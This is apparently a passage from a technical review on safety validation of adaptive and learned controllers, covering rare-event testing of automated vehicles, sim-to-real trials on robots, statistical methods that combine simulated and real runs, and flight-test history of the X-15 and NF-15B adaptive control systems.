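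The estimate is correct on average over many tests as long as the test gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure, but a single test can be far off if that probability is too small. Suppose ice appears in one real run out of 10,000 and always causes a crash, but the test includes it only once in a million runs. In 99% of tests with 10,000 runs, ice never appears and the estimate misses those crashes. In most of the remaining 1%, ice appears once, with a weight of 100, and the estimated rate of crashes on ice is 100 times the true rate.

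In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the best-known application to driving, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic around an automated car to create dangerous situations. At each step, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a manoeuvre that endangers the automated car, while all the other cars drive as in recorded traffic. Almost all moments on a highway are harmless, so the researchers deleted the harmless ones from the training data and joined up the rest. On a two-lane highway this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

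In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about 1.6 times in ten million drives of 400 m. In the trained traffic, it crashed about 3.2 times in a thousand, so each crash was weighted on average as 1/20,000 of a crash in ordinary traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% needed 91,000 drives in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. For a roundabout in Germany, the number of drives needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. These figures don't include training the traffic. After weighting, the types of crash and the speed differences at impact also matched those in ordinary traffic.

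The paper also reports a version that failed. When the network learned from traffic it was itself controlling, crashes rose during training and the test looked more effective, but it underestimated the crash rate. The error was detectable only because there were also results from 234 million ordinary drives to compare it with.

For adaptive controllers, the main limitation is that the test varied other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather. Extending it to a change in friction would require P, the real probability that a road turns wet at a particular moment before a car brakes. Recorded traffic gives good estimates for lane changes, but there are few records of hidden changes in a vehicle's own dynamics. If the tester assumes that one run in 1,000 is wet and the true rate is one in 100, the estimated rate of wet-road crashes will be ten times too low, no matter how many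 runs the simulator completes.

A 2025 journal article, cited in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments for connected and automated vehicles. In 2026 the emphasis moved from testing to training. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that combining crash data with data from simulated and real near misses can improve the safety of a driving algorithm by up to 90%. A developer who trains on near misses needs to test on different ones.

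### When the controller has a history

Unlike a policy without memory, an adaptive controller can respond differently to the same state depending on what came before. Testing it on one change after a fresh start therefore covers only part of its behaviour.

The basic conformal margin is a clear example, because it reacts more slowly the longer the predictions have been accurate. With an allowed failure probability of 2% and ten predictions per second, the delays are roughly as follows.

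| Accurate predictions before the change | Bad predictions needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (10 seconds) | 2 | 0.2 s |
| 500 (50 seconds) | 10 | 1 s |
| 36,000 (1 hour) | 720 | 72 s |

The controller would react quickly if the road changed ten seconds into a test, but slowly if it changed after an hour on dry roads. No test with short episodes could show the slow reaction. A designer who notices the problem can avoid it by discarding old errors.

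The number of possible histories grows quickly. If a road can be dry, wet or icy and changes five times during a drive, the conditions can occur in 96 different orders. If each change can happen at one of 20 moments, there are almost 1.5 million different drives, even with the speed and the distance to the wall held fixed. Nobody can test every combination for a realistic system, so the tester has to draw them at random, search them, or choose those that seem most likely to cause trouble, such as a return to earlier conditions, two changes in quick succession, or a change after a long calm period.

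Published experiments have only begun to test on patterns of change that were held out from tuning. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a car merging onto a highway and varies how often the conditions change. A parameter, p_stay, sets the probability that one episode's conditions carry over to the next. Tuning used values down to 0.85, at which conditions last about seven episodes on average. The held-out tests used 0.70 and 0.50, at which they last about three and two episodes. Conditions still changed only between episodes, and the experiment used three seeds.

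If a controller retrains as it runs, its policy changes after the test, and the test doesn't limit the failure rate of the updated policy. One solution is to freeze the weights and test every new version before release. If a developer tests 20 versions independently and calculates a 95% confidence bound on the failure rate of each, the chance that all 20 bounds hold could be as low as 36%. To show with 95% confidence that all 20 failure rates are below 1%, the developer needs about 600 runs without a failure for each version, instead of the 300 needed for a single version.

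Lee's work includes differential adaptive stress testing, which runs two versions of a system and searches for cases in which only one fails. After an update meant to help with wet roads, it could look for a dry road on which only the new version crashes. Like any search, it gives no probability of such a failure if it finds none.

If the controller has to learn during a drive, its weights can't be frozen, so the tester has to test the learning procedure. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the controller, takes it through a randomly drawn sequence of changes, and lasts as long as a real deployment. Any crash makes the whole run a failure. If 300 such runs produce no failures, at most 1% of deployments should fail, provided the real changes come from the same distribution. If one deployment consists of 1,000 drives, this takes 300,000 simulated drives. A single controller that completes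 300,000 drives in a row provides only one run, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%.

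## Trials that compare simulation with hardware

Only tests on the real machine can show how far a failure rate measured in simulation carries over to it. As and colleagues tested SPiDR, the method that raises a policy's cost wherever its training simulators disagree, first by training policies in one simulator and running them in a deliberately different one. They then tried the method on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot.

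### From one simulator to another

In five of the six simulated tasks, the test varied physical parameters that training had kept fixed. For instance, a policy for swinging up a pole on a cart trained with a single pole length and was then tested on longer and shorter poles. The tests for a four-legged robot included more slippery ground, a heavier or lighter torso, and some motors with half to twice their training strength.

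The sixth task, driving a race car past obstacles to a goal, had a structural mismatch between the training and test simulators. The training simulator used a simplified car model that left out the forces between tyre and ground. The test simulator added those forces and a detailed model of the motor.

SPiDR kept the average cost within budget in all six tasks, while plain domain randomisation and training on a single simulator did not. RAMU, which gives more weight to the worst predicted outcomes, did about as well as SPiDR on the robot tasks from the Real-World RL suite. On the race car, only SPiDR stayed within budget. As and colleagues tried to improve domain randomisation on the car by widening the range of its throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the violations continued. The wider range added faster and slower cars to the training simulation, but it did not add tyre sliding.

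It is a little surprising that SPiDR worked despite the missing tyre forces, because all the simulators omitted them, so their predictions could not differ on that account. The penalty probably made the car drive more slowly, which put less force on its tyres. If so, a penalty for other modelling errors happened to protect against this one too, much as allowing for a wide range of friction values can protect against a brake delay at some speeds.

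As and colleagues also checked whether the penalty was large enough by comparing it, in each task, with the difference between a policy's cost in the test simulator and its cost in training. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, though only slightly for the simulated humanoid. An engineer can't make this check before the first run on hardware, because it requires the policy's cost on that hardware.

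### A race car and a four-legged robot

Motion-capture cameras tracked the real race car's position and orientation. The cost of hitting one of the three obstacles grew with the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena also had a cost. Each policy had five trials.

The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk forwards, walk sideways and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each time step when any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, because legs that swing too far can hit each other and make the robot fall. Each policy had ten trials with the same command sequences.

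Policies trained with domain randomisation stayed within the cost limit in the training simulator but exceeded it on both machines, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both machines. The paper describes the violations as dramatic but gives the measured costs only in graphs. On the quadruped, the result was the same when As and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm, SAC, with PPO.

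Safety did not reduce performance much. The race car even did its task better with SPiDR, because the policies trained with domain randomisation drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the quadruped, both methods lost about the same amount of reward going from simulation to hardware.

On the quadruped, SPiDR's policies completed every trial, while RAMU's followed the commands in only 12% of trials, with a reported spread of 4.8 percentage points, and the robot fell in the rest. But RAMU trained on a single simulator with its default settings, while SPiDR trained on many randomised ones. As and colleagues think this difference is the main reason for the falls and suggest combining the two methods. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether RAMU's weighting of bad outcomes is a good idea.

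After ten trials without a fall, the true fall rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and after five it could be 45%. As and colleagues also used trials on the real race car to help set the weight of SPiDR's penalty. They tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and report that with 45 SPiDR met the limit and performed well. The first run, at the largest weight, can be a fair test of transfer without real data. The results at the final weight are less independent, because the engineers chose it by watching the same car. New trials at that weight would fix this.

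The trials give stronger evidence for the contrast between SPiDR and domain randomisation than for SPiDR's own safety. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation each time but exceeded it on two very different machines, and on one of them with two learning algorithms. For these policies, meeting the limit in the training simulator was evidently poor evidence of safety on hardware.

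### Fine-tuning on a little real data

SPiDR's policies did not adapt on the hardware. Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, tested a controller that does. Their method, SafeDPA, has four phases:

1. In simulation, a neural network learns to predict the next state from the present state, the action and a short numerical summary of the current conditions, such as the drag on a car. A policy then learns the task using the same summary.
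2. A second network learns to estimate the summary from recent states and actions, because a real robot can't read its conditions from the simulator.
3. A small amount of real data corrects the prediction model and the second network.
4. During operation, a control barrier function filters the policy's actions.

The filter uses the same barrier condition as RL-CBF, with a margin ε for errors in the learned model:

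predicted h at the next step ≥ (1 − η) × h now + ε

where η again limits how fast h may fall. Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle, now 1 m, with η at 0.1 and ε at 5 cm. The filter then accepts an action only if the predicted distance is at least 95 cm. If the prediction is at most 5 cm too optimistic, the true distance will be at least 90 cm, as the barrier condition requires.

The safety theorem makes two explicit assumptions. The errors of the learned model and of the estimated summary must stay below known bounds in every state, for every action and under all conditions. The true dynamics and the learned model must also change at a limited rate when their inputs change. The margin then has to exceed

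error of the model + error of the summary × sensitivity to the summary

with each error at its largest. (The theorem as printed subtracts ε from the required value, which would loosen the condition. The filter adds it, and the argument only works that way.) Like other barrier proofs, this one also assumes that some available action satisfies the condition.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exact error bounds are hard to obtain and suggest estimating the margin from the fine-tuning data. But those data came from the car driving in circles on open ground with nothing attached, so the estimate would cover the model's errors for an ordinary car but not for one dragging a chair. The bound on the summary is also hardest to meet just after the dynamics change.

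The hardware was a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle of the floor. Training used 20 million simulated steps, with a random drag force as the changing condition. The real data came to about 20,000 steps, or 0.1% of that number, which the car could collect in 17 minutes at 20 steps per second. Xiao and colleagues then tested the car alone, towing a cardboard box, and towing a chair. They also demonstrated it towing a heavier chair. Neither the simulator nor the fine-tuning had included these objects.

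The baselines were SafeDPA without fine-tuning and RMA-P, a version of an existing adaptive controller, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained with a penalty for collisions. The table gives the share of trials in which the car avoided a collision.

| Controller | Car alone | With box | With chair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 75% | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 34% | 70% | 45% | 50% |
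| RMA-P | 25% | 50% | 25% | 33% |

Fine-tuning accounts for much of the gain. It also made the model's predictions about ten times more accurate on recorded drives with and without the attached objects. The abstract reports a 300% increase in safety rate over the baselines, but by these averages SafeDPA's rate was about 165% higher than RMA-P's.

Surprisingly, the car with nothing attached (first column) was the most dangerous case, or tied for it, for all three controllers. SafeDPA hit the obstacle in a quarter of those trials, even though its fine-tuning data came from the car in this configuration. The attached objects were new to the controller but did not make the task harder, perhaps because a car towing a chair moves more slowly. Success with the chair is therefore weak evidence that SafeDPA can handle a dangerous change. A better test would include a disturbance that lengthens the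 stopping distance, such as a smooth patch of floor.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials. If there were 20 in each column, a measured 75% would be compatible with a true rate from 51% to 91%, and 90% with a rate from 68% to 99%, so the differences between SafeDPA's columns could be due to chance. The collision rate is still much higher than the simulation results would suggest. In a simulated navigation task with a constant force from varying directions, SafeDPA was safe in 97.5% of cases, and on a simulated pendulum in wind it had no violations.

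Each object was also attached for a whole trial, so the car never had to detect a new load while already heading for the obstacle. A longer rope would be enough to test this, because a few metres of slack would delay the drag until partway through the run.

### Learning on the real robot

SafeDPA fine-tunes its model but leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) train a policy with a cost limit in randomised simulation, then continue training it on a real robot arm with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in simulation.

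The main task was to move the arm to one of four targets and balance there. An episode ended with a cost if either of the two moving joints reached a preset rotation limit. After simulated training on all four targets, the arm practised each target in turn for 100 episodes of at most ten seconds. The cost limit during this stage was a tenth of the limit in simulation, to discourage risky experiments.

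This design let Josifovski and colleagues separate the effect of training for safety as well as reward on the real arm from the effect of protecting the old weights. They tried all four combinations of using or omitting each, and compared them with the unchanged original policy, each with five seeds.

Training only for reward made a reasonably safe policy less safe. It learned to move faster, overshot the targets and ran into the joint limits, and it did not recover with or without protection of the old weights. When training included the cost, the arm stayed within the limit on average and learned to approach difficult targets slowly or stop short of them. Without protection, however, it became good at the current target and worse at the others. Only the full method improved on the original policy across all four targets. It adapted more slowly, which matters most when the original policy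 is unsafe on the new target.

A second task was to grasp a small box on a stand. The experimenters trained the policy for 100 episodes, about half an hour of movement, with the box in one position. They also ran the same procedure in a simulator they had adjusted to resemble the real arm.

| | Success before adaptation | Success after adaptation | Average cost before | Average cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
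| Adjusted simulator | 20% | 40% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Real arm | 20% | 60% | 0.1 | 0 |

The simulator correctly predicted that adaptation would help but underestimated the improvement. However, the percentages come from only five seeds. If the experimenters tested each policy once, successes on hardware rose from one in five to three in five, and chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about a quarter of the time.

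Such learning is possible because mistakes on this arm have minor consequences. In the grasping task, the joint limits were 10 degrees inside the mechanical limits, and the robot stopped after a collision. An arm that reaches a limit can start the next episode a moment later, whereas a full-size car cannot recover so easily from a crash.

The experiment shows adaptation from a simulated arm to a real one. Only the targets changed during the reaching task, not the arm, so the experiment did not test the effects of wear or a failing motor. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any later change in the real system falls within the range covered by simulated training, and their method can't yet detect a change by itself.

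### Smaller steps towards the real system

A developer can add a stage between a simulator and the final environment, as Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023) do in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*. According to As and colleagues, the method fine-tunes the policy in a more accurate simulator before deployment and was tested on real robots.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* also offers a generalisation guarantee. Such guarantees use results from a sample of environments to put an upper bound on the failure rate in new environments from the same distribution. If the robot trained in the sampled environments, good results there may partly reflect familiarity, so the bound must also allow for what the policy learned from those particular environments.

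In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) adjust how cautious the policy is instead of adding a stage. Like SafeDPA, their controller estimates a numerical summary of its environment from recent experience. It also predicts a range of possible future costs for each action. At first it judges actions only by the highest costs in this range. As its estimate of the environment improves, it includes more of the lower costs.

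The reason for starting cautiously is a bound on the cost of a policy that judges actions by their average outcome:

real cost ≤ d + L × (error of the estimated summary)

where d is the budget and L measures how strongly the cost depends on the summary. If the budget is 10, L is 5 and the error is initially 0.6, the cost could reach 13, so the policy needs enough extra caution to lower its cost by 3. When the error has fallen to 0.1, a reduction of 0.5 is enough. Han and Feng use simulation to work out how fast the error should fall and how much caution each stage requires. If the real system is harder to identify than the simulated ones, the controller will relax too early.

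Their "deployment" took place in 64 newly generated simulated environments. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the new method had an average cost of 8.86. Without the adjustable caution, the cost started above the limit and fell as experience accumulated. The method is meant to handle this temporary excess. SPiDR averaged 11.20 in the same task, slightly over the limit, but 18.53 in a simulated driving task with a limit of 20. This independent test of SPiDR suggests that its penalty doesn't keep the cost within the limit in every new set of conditions.

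Han and Feng assume that the real environment is one that the training distribution could produce and that it stays fixed. They name a sudden change from dry to icy pavement as a problem for future work.

### Whether a simulator picks the right controller

A developer with several candidate controllers may only need the simulator to rank them correctly. One way to measure this is to count how many of all possible pairs have the same safer controller in simulation and on the real system. Han and Feng's navigation results illustrate this calculation, with their new environments in place of a real system.

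| Training method | Cost in training | Cost in new environments | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng's method | 9.46 | 8.86 | −0.60 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.63 | 35.92 | 26.29 |
| Single simulator | 9.70 | 29.62 | 19.92 |
| Training with disturbed observations | 9.76 | 24.07 | 14.31 |
| SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.20 | 1.25 |

The two columns of costs rank the five methods differently, agreeing on the order of only four of the ten pairs. Without Han and Feng's own method, the order is exactly reversed. There is no deep reason for the reversal, since the training costs differ by less than their random variation. Algorithms for constrained problems let the cost rise until it reaches the limit, because a higher cost usually allows a higher return. All the candidates therefore end training with nearly the same cost, so a developer can't use it to tell them apart.

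A test in a different simulator can be much more informative. In the experiments by As and colleagues, domain randomisation and SPiDR both looked safe in training. Only SPiDR was safe in the race car simulator with tyre forces, and the same was true on the real car. For robot arms, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) cites several projects in which simulation ranked policies in much the same order as real-world tests. Those rankings mostly concern task performance, and a simulator that predicts success well may still miss the failures that matter for safety.

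Even a correct ranking does not show whether the best controller is safe enough. For example, suppose the vehicle approaches a wall at 10 m/s on a dry road, and one controller brakes from 8 m away and another from 7 m. A simulator that omits the 0.2-second brake delay predicts that the vehicle will stop 1.6 m short of the wall with the first controller and 0.6 m short with the second. It correctly ranks the first as safer, but with the delay the vehicle hits the wall in both cases, at 2.4 and 4.6 m/s.

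The second thing to measure is therefore the error in the predicted safety, as in the last column of the table. For a controller that will run on real equipment, this is

underestimate = measured real cost − cost predicted in simulation

The gap between simulation and hardware depends on the controller as much as on the simulator. With the same training and test environments, the underestimate was 26 for domain randomisation and about 1 for SPiDR. A policy that drives slowly and keeps its distance rarely reaches the states where the simulator is wrong. An engineer who measures a small gap with a cautious policy therefore has no reason to expect the same gap with a faster one.

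### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If the simulator's error is reasonably consistent, a few real runs can correct an estimate from many simulated ones. The experimenter draws a set of test conditions at random, runs the controller in each of them on the real machine, and recreates the same conditions in simulation. Thousands of further simulated runs cover more conditions. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions, then gives

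estimate = average of the further simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

The first term is precise but may be biased. The second measures the bias and removes it.

Suppose a small robot car makes 50 real runs through randomly drawn obstacle courses, and the experimenter repeats each course in simulation.

| | Simulated run fails | Simulated run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Real run fails | 4 | 3 |
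| Real run succeeds | 1 | 42 |

The real car fails in 7 of these 50 runs, or 14%. In another 5,000 simulated courses, the car fails 12% of the time. The average difference between the paired results is (3 − 1)/50, or 4 percentage points. Adding this to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

The estimate's standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 4.0 percentage points. With the 50 real runs alone it would be 4.9, and reaching 4.0 would take about 76 real runs. Adding the simulations therefore reduced the standard error as much as about 26 more real runs would have, even though the simulator predicted the wrong outcome in four of the 50 courses.

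*Control variates* are an older version of the same idea, in which the experimenter decides how far to trust the simulator:

estimate = real average − β × (simulated average over the pairs − simulated average over the further runs)

With β at 1, this is the previous formula, and with β at 0, it ignores the simulator. The best value is the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. In the example it is 0.73, which gives an estimate of 15.5% and a standard error of 3.8 points. If the number of simulated runs is very large, the best β reduces the variance of the estimate to

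(1 − ρ²) × variance with real runs alone

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%.

Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made 3D models of them for the simulator. To make each pair of real and simulated runs as similar as possible, they used the same random seed in both and averaged the simulated result over 20 starting positions close to the real one. Their score gave partial credit, for instance when the arm grasped an object but failed to put it down in the right place.

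| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of paired results | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up one object, five positions | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

Each case used 60 paired trials. In the first case, 700 additional simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.187 to 0.160. More simulations would not have narrowed it much further because the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of pairs.

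The last two rows cover the same robot, policy and simulator, and differ only in that the last row leaves out the hardest starting position. The simulator correctly showed that this position was harder than the others, which accounted for the correlation. Among the easier positions, it could not predict which attempts would fail. A correlation measured over a wide range of conditions can therefore disappear over a narrower one, so a developer who wants to use simulation for ordinary driving should not rely on a correlation that comes mainly from a few extreme tests.

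The saving also depends on the kind of confidence interval. In a test that used one simulator in place of the real world, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from a control-variate method could miss the true average more often than they should. The method estimates its uncertainty from the few available pairs and can underestimate it. Badithela and colleagues' own intervals are valid for any number of trials, but only if all the conditions come from the same distribution. This held only approximately in the hardware experiments, because most of the further simulations used objects from an online collection.

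Rare failures are a more serious problem for safety. If neither the real car nor the simulated one fails in any of the 50 paired courses, all the differences are zero. The formula then leaves the simulated failure rate unchanged, and a standard error calculated from those differences is also zero, even though 50 real runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Badithela and colleagues avoid this false precision by using intervals that allow for differences not yet observed, but the intervals are wide, and no formula can recover information about crashes from pairs that contain none. It helps to measure something that varies in every run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. If the real car consistently passes 20 cm closer than the simulated one, experimenters can detect this dangerous error before the first collision.

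Paired real and simulated runs can also be scarce, because once the controller has retrained, old real results no longer match new simulated ones. *X4Val* (2026) extends control variates to this situation. It trains a model on related data, such as real runs of earlier versions and simulations under other conditions, and uses the model's predictions where paired runs are missing. The estimate is still based on real measurements of the current system, and the benefit again depends on how well the predictions correlate with them.

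The same correction can improve the training itself. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), the algorithm takes each recorded real step, resets the simulator to the same state and repeats the action there. The difference between the real and simulated outcomes corrects what the policy learns from a much larger number of simulated steps. One real run of 1,000 steps therefore supplies 1,000 comparisons. However, these comparisons reflect conditions during that run, so if a dry road has since become wet, the correction still applies to the dry road.

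## Flight tests and the rules for moving from simulation to the field

Aviation has the longest record of controllers that adapt in operation, and the record includes a fatal accident. On 15 November 1967 the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

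### How the X-15's controller adapted

In dense air, a small movement of the X-15's tail surfaces turned it sharply. At high altitude those surfaces did almost nothing, so small rockets, called *reaction controls*, had to turn it instead. The aircraft's controller compared the turn rate the pilot commanded with the measured one and moved the tail in proportion to the difference. The *gain* determines how far the tail moves for a given difference. The aircraft responds weakly if the gain is too low. Too high a gain makes the controller overcorrect, and the aircraft or its tail surfaces start to oscillate.

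The best gain depends on speed and air density, but the adaptive controller, the MH-96, measured neither. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised the gain until the control loop was almost unstable, then held it there. A filter isolated oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would become unstable. The controller lowered the gain when these oscillations exceeded a preset level and raised it otherwise, so the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data.

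The method works only if the oscillations in that frequency band show how close the loop is to instability. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), list other sources of the same frequencies, including turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's movements. Any of these could push the gain too low. A large, slow signal could instead saturate the electronics, hiding the oscillation and letting the gain climb past the stable value.

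### What the ground simulator found

Before the first flight, engineers connected the controller to a simulator with a full-size working copy of the X-15's control system, from the cockpit sticks to the actuators. An analog computer calculated the aircraft's motion. A system based on the same concept had already flown on an F-101 jet, but the X-15's linkages had much more lost motion, and the engineers soon found problems in the simulator that this caused. For example, the pilot's stick shook at high gain, and they had to slow down part of the actuators.

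The MH-96 switched on the reaction controls when its gain was high, which normally meant thin air. In simulator tests that bear on the accident, a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to switch them off for a moment. The engineers filtered out large, slow stick movements and changed the switching logic to tolerate short dips in gain.

The simulator also showed what happened when the controller commanded the tail surfaces to move faster than they could. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and their maximum speed was 26 degrees per second. A large pitch command could therefore use up all the available speed and leave the aircraft without roll control. According to NASA's 1971 report, the aircraft briefly lost roll control this way on two flights. At least one of them must have come before the accident, because the aircraft never flew again after it.

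Engineers discovered one problem only in flight, when the older stability system set the tail surfaces vibrating. The MH-96 would have made the vibration worse because its gain was much higher, so they added a filter. The filter's delay caused new oscillations, and they eventually had to lower the whole range of gains.

### The last flight

The motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc a minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet. The resulting electrical disturbance lasted nearly three minutes, according to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The noise repeatedly drove the gain down and slowed its recovery. This would have mattered little in dense air, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the reaction controls switched on when the average gain reached the 90% level and off when it fell to 60%, so a single dip below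 60% switched them off and a recovery to 85% did not switch them back on. They stayed off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere.

This weakness had appeared in the simulator, where the pilot's stick caused it. The fix handled slow stick movements and short dips in gain, but evidently not noise that lasted for minutes.

Adams had no light or gauge showing that the reaction controls were off. The aircraft's nose drifted to the right. After the peak of the flight, he switched to a separate manual control for the rockets, but he apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes and turned the nose further the wrong way. At 240,000 feet, the aircraft was flying sideways and entered a spin.

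During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the oscillations that normally lowered the gain, so it rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and dived into thickening air, where the gain should have dropped quickly but stayed high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed, and Adams could no longer effectively control pitch or roll. According to Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after this oscillation started.

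### How much of it was the controller's fault

Thompson and Welsh conclude that the adaptive concept was not solely to blame but could not be cleared of blame either. The system functioned as designed, but its designers had not considered this combination of conditions and pilot response. Thompson and Welsh also note that the other X-15s flew satisfactorily beyond Mach 6 with simpler fixed-gain systems, and they advise designers to check that an adaptive system has distinct advantages before choosing one.

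Barshi and colleagues name management's failure to require environmental testing of the experiment as an underlying cause of the accident. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the malfunctions. They do agree that loads from the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented its destruction. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrows from the MH-96 concept.

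Simulation had shown part of the danger, since the rate limit and the link between gain and rockets were known. But it had mainly been good at testing changes in the aircraft's parameters. In an X-15 simulator study, NASA varied the aircraft's basic stability until the aircraft was impossible to fly unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. However, NASA describes those results as typical of operation near the ideal gain, and says the system did not operate near that gain most of the time.

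A later simulation shows why explaining accidents this way calls for caution. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, dived and spun, much like the real one. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the flight, and the three researchers concluded that this controller would have made every X-15 flight safe.

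That is far too strong. In NASA's accounts, the noise lowered the gain and disabled the rockets, and no tail surface lost most of its effect. Dydek and colleagues describe a model that limits how far the tail surfaces can move, but they mention no limit on how fast, although the speed limit was central to the break-up. The model also could not reproduce the recovery from the spin. A simulation can evidently produce the right sequence of events from the wrong cause, so a controller that copes with the simulated cause has not been tested on the real one.

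### Neural networks on a modified F-15

Four decades later NASA flew a neural network that adjusted itself in flight. The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with two extra control surfaces, called canards, near the front. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a conventional controller that made the aircraft follow a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond to the stick. When the aircraft's response differed from the model's, the network added a correction.

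The network was small. Its pitch part was a weighted sum of seven inputs, and 80 times a second the software updated each weight roughly as follows:

change in weight = −learning rate × error × input × time step

with a further term that damped the growth of the weight. Two restrictions kept it in check. The weights had fixed limits, and the learning ignored errors smaller than a threshold, the *dead zone*. To choose the dead zone, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in simulation without any failure and set it at 120% of the errors they saw.

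In the main test, software froze the left half of the horizontal tail, although the surface still worked. Pulling the stick back then produced half the usual pitching force and caused more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. For precise tracking, both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2.

| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, no network | Pilot A, network | Pilot B, no network | Pilot B, network |
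|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network clearly improved one of the six cases, in which the aircraft responded faster in pitch and unwanted roll fell by about 30%. The network made things worse for Pilot B, who in two cases got into a roll oscillation that his own corrections kept going.

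Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a pitch weight that fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. A larger value of one roll weight would have stopped it, but that weight barely changed because formation flying consists mostly of small pitch corrections, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The dead zone's threshold had come from simulated manoeuvres that were evidently rougher than formation flying. Lowering the threshold would let the network respond, but could make it too sensitive.

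The pilots also adapted, and Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 with practice, a larger improvement than any the network brought. He and Pilot B had learned, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally. This made pitch and roll errors occur together, which may have affected what the network learned. The engineers had expected the frozen surface to degrade the handling much more, which would have left the network more to improve.

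### An aircraft made less stable on purpose

In another series of tests, the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards responded to its angle to the airflow. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the tests built up in steps, and that at each level the crew flew first without the network and then with it.

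A *gain margin* measures how far the strength of a control loop can change before the aircraft becomes unstable. At the mildest setting, the loop could lose 46% of its strength. At the most severe, it could lose only 7%, and when Bosworth wrote, the crew had flown that setting only with the network off. The most severe setting they had flown with the network on had a margin of 18% with it off. Flying each setting with the network off first shows whether the aircraft will still be flyable if the network misbehaves and the monitors switch it off.

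The network improved the stability margins and brought the response closer to the reference model. However, its weights kept changing as long as the pilot manoeuvred, so a margin measured at one moment may not hold a minute later.

Flight tests also revealed an error in the simulation, though it was on the safe side. In a summary of the programme, Bosworth notes that the aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted, so the artificial failure was milder than intended and the software needed a stronger one. Turbulence and sensor noise, which engineers had reason to worry about after the X-15, did not harm the learning. The safety monitors disengaged the system only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

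### Learned policies on the X-62A

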